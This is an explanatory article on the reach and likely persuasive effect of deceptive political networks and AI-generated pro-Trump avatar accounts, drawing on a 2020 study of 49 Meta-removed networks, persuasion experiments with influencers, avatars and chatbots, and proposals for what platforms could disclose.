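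A study examined 49 networks that Meta had caught misleading people about who was behind them. It covered what American adults saw between 26 June 2020 and 15 February 2021, and counted a Facebook post as viewed if it was on screen for more than a quarter of a second. Meta had classed 13 of the networks as coordinated inauthentic behavior, which here meant efforts to manipulate public debate. The operators of the other 36 wanted money, and usually posted about American politics to draw people to websites where they could profit from the clicks.

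The table leaves out people who saw only ads. With them included, the networks reached at least 37 million Facebook users, or 15% of the active American adults on Facebook, and 3 million Instagram users, or 2% of those on Instagram.

| | Political networks | Financially motivated networks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 13 | 36 |
| Share of their Facebook posts about politics and social issues | 65% | 32% |
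| Facebook users reached | 15.3 million | 27.7 million |
| Views on Facebook | 55.9 million | 119.4 million |
| Instagram users reached | 2.9 million | About 35,000 |

Three of the 49 networks accounted for more than 70% of the people reached, while eight reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each. Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative nonprofit Turning Point USA, ran the largest network, which used fake profiles of ordinary Americans. Its posts reached 13.4 million Facebook users, but only 1.3 million saw a post directly from one of its accounts, and most people saw the posts because real users had reshared them. Another of the three was a group in Kosovo that copied material from Fox News and reached about 10.5 million.

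The people who saw these posts were older and more conservative than the average Facebook user, whether the network was run to win votes or to make money. They also spent more time on Facebook.

Among study participants who encountered any of the networks in the 41 days before the election, the networks' posts made up an average of only 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. For the most exposed 1%, the share was 3% or more.

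These figures are probably too low, because Meta can't have caught every network and hadn't kept all the data on those it did catch. Appel and colleagues also had no way to check whether Meta's list was complete. Posts on Facebook in 2020 spread largely through resharing, whereas TikTok relies much more on recommendations, so an avatar's videos may spread there without real supporters sharing them.

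### What this means for "just spam"

TikTok's finding that the 304 accounts belonged to spammers is some evidence of what the operators wanted. It is very little evidence of how many voters saw the accounts, since the networks that were after money in 2020 reached almost twice as many Facebook users as the political ones.

Financially motivated networks reached more people than political ones partly because there were nearly three times as many of them. The average political network had a larger audience. On Instagram, political networks reached far more people, almost entirely because of one network that Meta traced to Mexico and Venezuela. A platform might reasonably give more attention to a single influence operation than to a single spammer, but it would be hard to justify neglecting spammers as a group.

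Platforms still disclose much less about these accounts than about influence operations. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), for example, includes case studies of operations from Russia, Iran, Israel and several other countries, and technical clues that other researchers can use to look for them. Appel and colleagues want platforms to release data on every deceptive network that discusses politics, whatever its motive. Their findings on concentration also suggest that a company short of moderators should start with the accounts that have the largest audiences and consider their motives later.

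In Stanford's *Research reveals financial motives behind deceptive political posts* (2026), Jennifer Pan, who co-wrote the study, asked whether people would still share these posts if they realized the posts might come from a scam network run only to make money.

### Whether an invented supporter can change minds

No published experiment seems to have shown pro-Trump avatars to American voters and measured the effect. The experiment closest in format used human influencers and a different subject. Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026), in *Foreign influencer operations*, built a copy of the TikTok app and had about 8,600 Americans use it for four minutes. Some people's feeds included real videos by influencers who praise China, some included Chinese state media, and the rest included neither. Most participants could skip any video.

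Each extra minute of the influencers' videos raised people's opinion of China by 0.1 points on a four-point scale. State media lowered it by about half as much. At the influencers' rate, watching five ten-second avatar clips would shift someone's opinion by 0.08 points. That probably overstates the avatars' effect, since most Americans have much firmer opinions about Trump than about China. The videos also had no effect on whether people signed a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre, and nobody knows how long the change in opinion lasted.

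An AI avatar might persuade voters as well as a human influencer. KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media* reports on a Utah Valley University study in which synthetic videos changed opinions as much as real ones and viewers found them at least as credible. But *Let's Get Reel* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI video did not produce stronger emotional responses than the text versions.

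The largest effects in recent research come from chatbots. In a study published in *Nature*, more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favored one of the 2024 presidential candidates. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that the pro-Harris version moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale. A *Science* study tested about 77,000 people in Britain on 700 political issues. Ynetnews covered both studies under the headline *AI bots sway voters four times more than campaign ads, studies show*.

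It would be a mistake to apply those numbers to the avatars. According to *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the chatbots in the *Nature* study persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence, though some of the facts were wrong, whereas most of the avatar videos that reporters quoted contain no facts. The videos also don't converse with viewers, but that may matter less. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion*, describes a study in which a single basic AI-written argument worked as well as a dialogue, with shifts of 2.5 to 4 points. However, participants in that study were given an argument, and they read it to the end because a researcher had asked them to.

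A chatbot can make a good case, but PsyPost's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* points out that it is difficult to get large numbers of people to discuss politics with one. The avatars attracted attention easily but offered little argument.

The best precedent from a real election also suggests that accounts like these may not win votes. In 2016, Russian operators posed as Americans on Twitter. Incerti and colleagues cite a later study that found no discernible effect on the attitudes or behavior of people who saw the operators' posts. They also cite a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which social media creators substantially affected political attitudes. But those creators were real people, and the AI-generated avatars seem more like the Russian operators' fake Americans.

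### The impression of a majority

Andrew Yoon worried instead about the number of videos, which he told Hsu seemed designed "to give a false sense of a majority opinion". The videos could lead viewers to overestimate Trump's popularity without changing their own view of him. That might make supporters more confident or opponents less willing to speak up. It could also backfire if supporters decided that the election was safe and stayed at home.

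Persuasion experiments usually ask people only about their own views, so they miss changes in how much support people think a cause has. Wack and Parry (2025), in *Synthetic Diversity*, measured both. They made AI avatar advertisements for a movement that wants South Africa's Western Cape to secede, a cause associated with the country's White minority. Groups aligned with the movement had already used AI to invent non-White supporters. Avatars who shared a viewer's ethnicity did more than other avatars to raise both the viewer's own support and the viewer's estimate of support in society, even when the ads carried AI labels.

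This experiment comes closest to Yoon's argument. It is also relevant to a recurring character in the Times investigation, a Black woman in a red MAGA hat and aviator sunglasses. Her operator may have hoped to reach Black voters, or to persuade White voters that Trump's support was broader than they thought. But the South African experiment mostly shows that some avatars work better than others. Its subject was a fringe movement, and few people probably knew how popular it was, whereas Americans get constant news about Trump's popularity from polls and elections.

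Low exposure is a bigger problem for the argument. At the 2020 average of 0.3%, a Facebook user who saw 1,000 political posts would have seen three from fake networks, too few to look like a majority. A TikTok user whose recommendations showed one avatar after another could have had a very different experience. If the 2020 pattern held, many of those users already supported Trump, so the illusion of a majority would have been strongest among voters he didn't need to win over.

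### Why the result doesn't settle it

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the pro-Trump avatars' reach between May and the election. GRAIL's only public count is still the dozen accounts in the April article. Researchers did track paid political ads, which, unlike the avatars, had sponsors and budgets they could look up. The Wesleyan Media Project identified 220 AI-generated political ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

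The Republicans then lost control of both chambers of Congress, but this doesn't show that the avatars failed, because we don't know how the party would have done without them. They may have made no difference, slightly reduced the losses, or annoyed enough people to add to them. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported on how AI advertising fared, but a defeat doesn't prove that ads had no effect either. Talarico was among the most deepfaked candidates of the year and won his race in Texas, though he might have won by more without the deepfakes.

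An effect could also have been far too small to detect. If the avatars reached 15 million American voters and won over one in a thousand, that would be 15,000 votes, or about 34 in each House district. Even one in a hundred would be about 345 per district. A shift that size could decide an extremely close race, but nobody could distinguish it from the effects of the war in Iran, the economy and the candidates.

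### What the platforms could release

Reach is easier to measure, and the companies may already have the data, which they could publish without naming any viewers. For each account they removed, they could report how many American adults saw its videos, for how long, and whether the videos came from the recommended feed. To test Yoon's idea, they could also report the share of each person's political viewing that came from avatars.

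The effect is much harder to measure, even with a platform's full cooperation. Appel and colleagues had survey answers from 72,962 consenting users, but only two of the 49 networks had reached enough of them to analyze. Users who saw posts from those two networks were worse at telling true claims from false ones. The difference largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for what those users were like before they saw the posts, and the researchers warn that even the adjusted results can't show whether the posts had an effect.

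A randomized test would be more convincing. When a platform suspects a group of accounts but hasn't finished its review, it could hide them from a random half of users and later survey both halves about Trump and how popular they think he is. No one would see more fakes than they would have anyway. The test would need very many people, since most users in either group would never have come across an avatar.

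It is too late to do that for the 304 accounts, but TikTok could still count the people who saw them if it kept the viewing records when it removed them.
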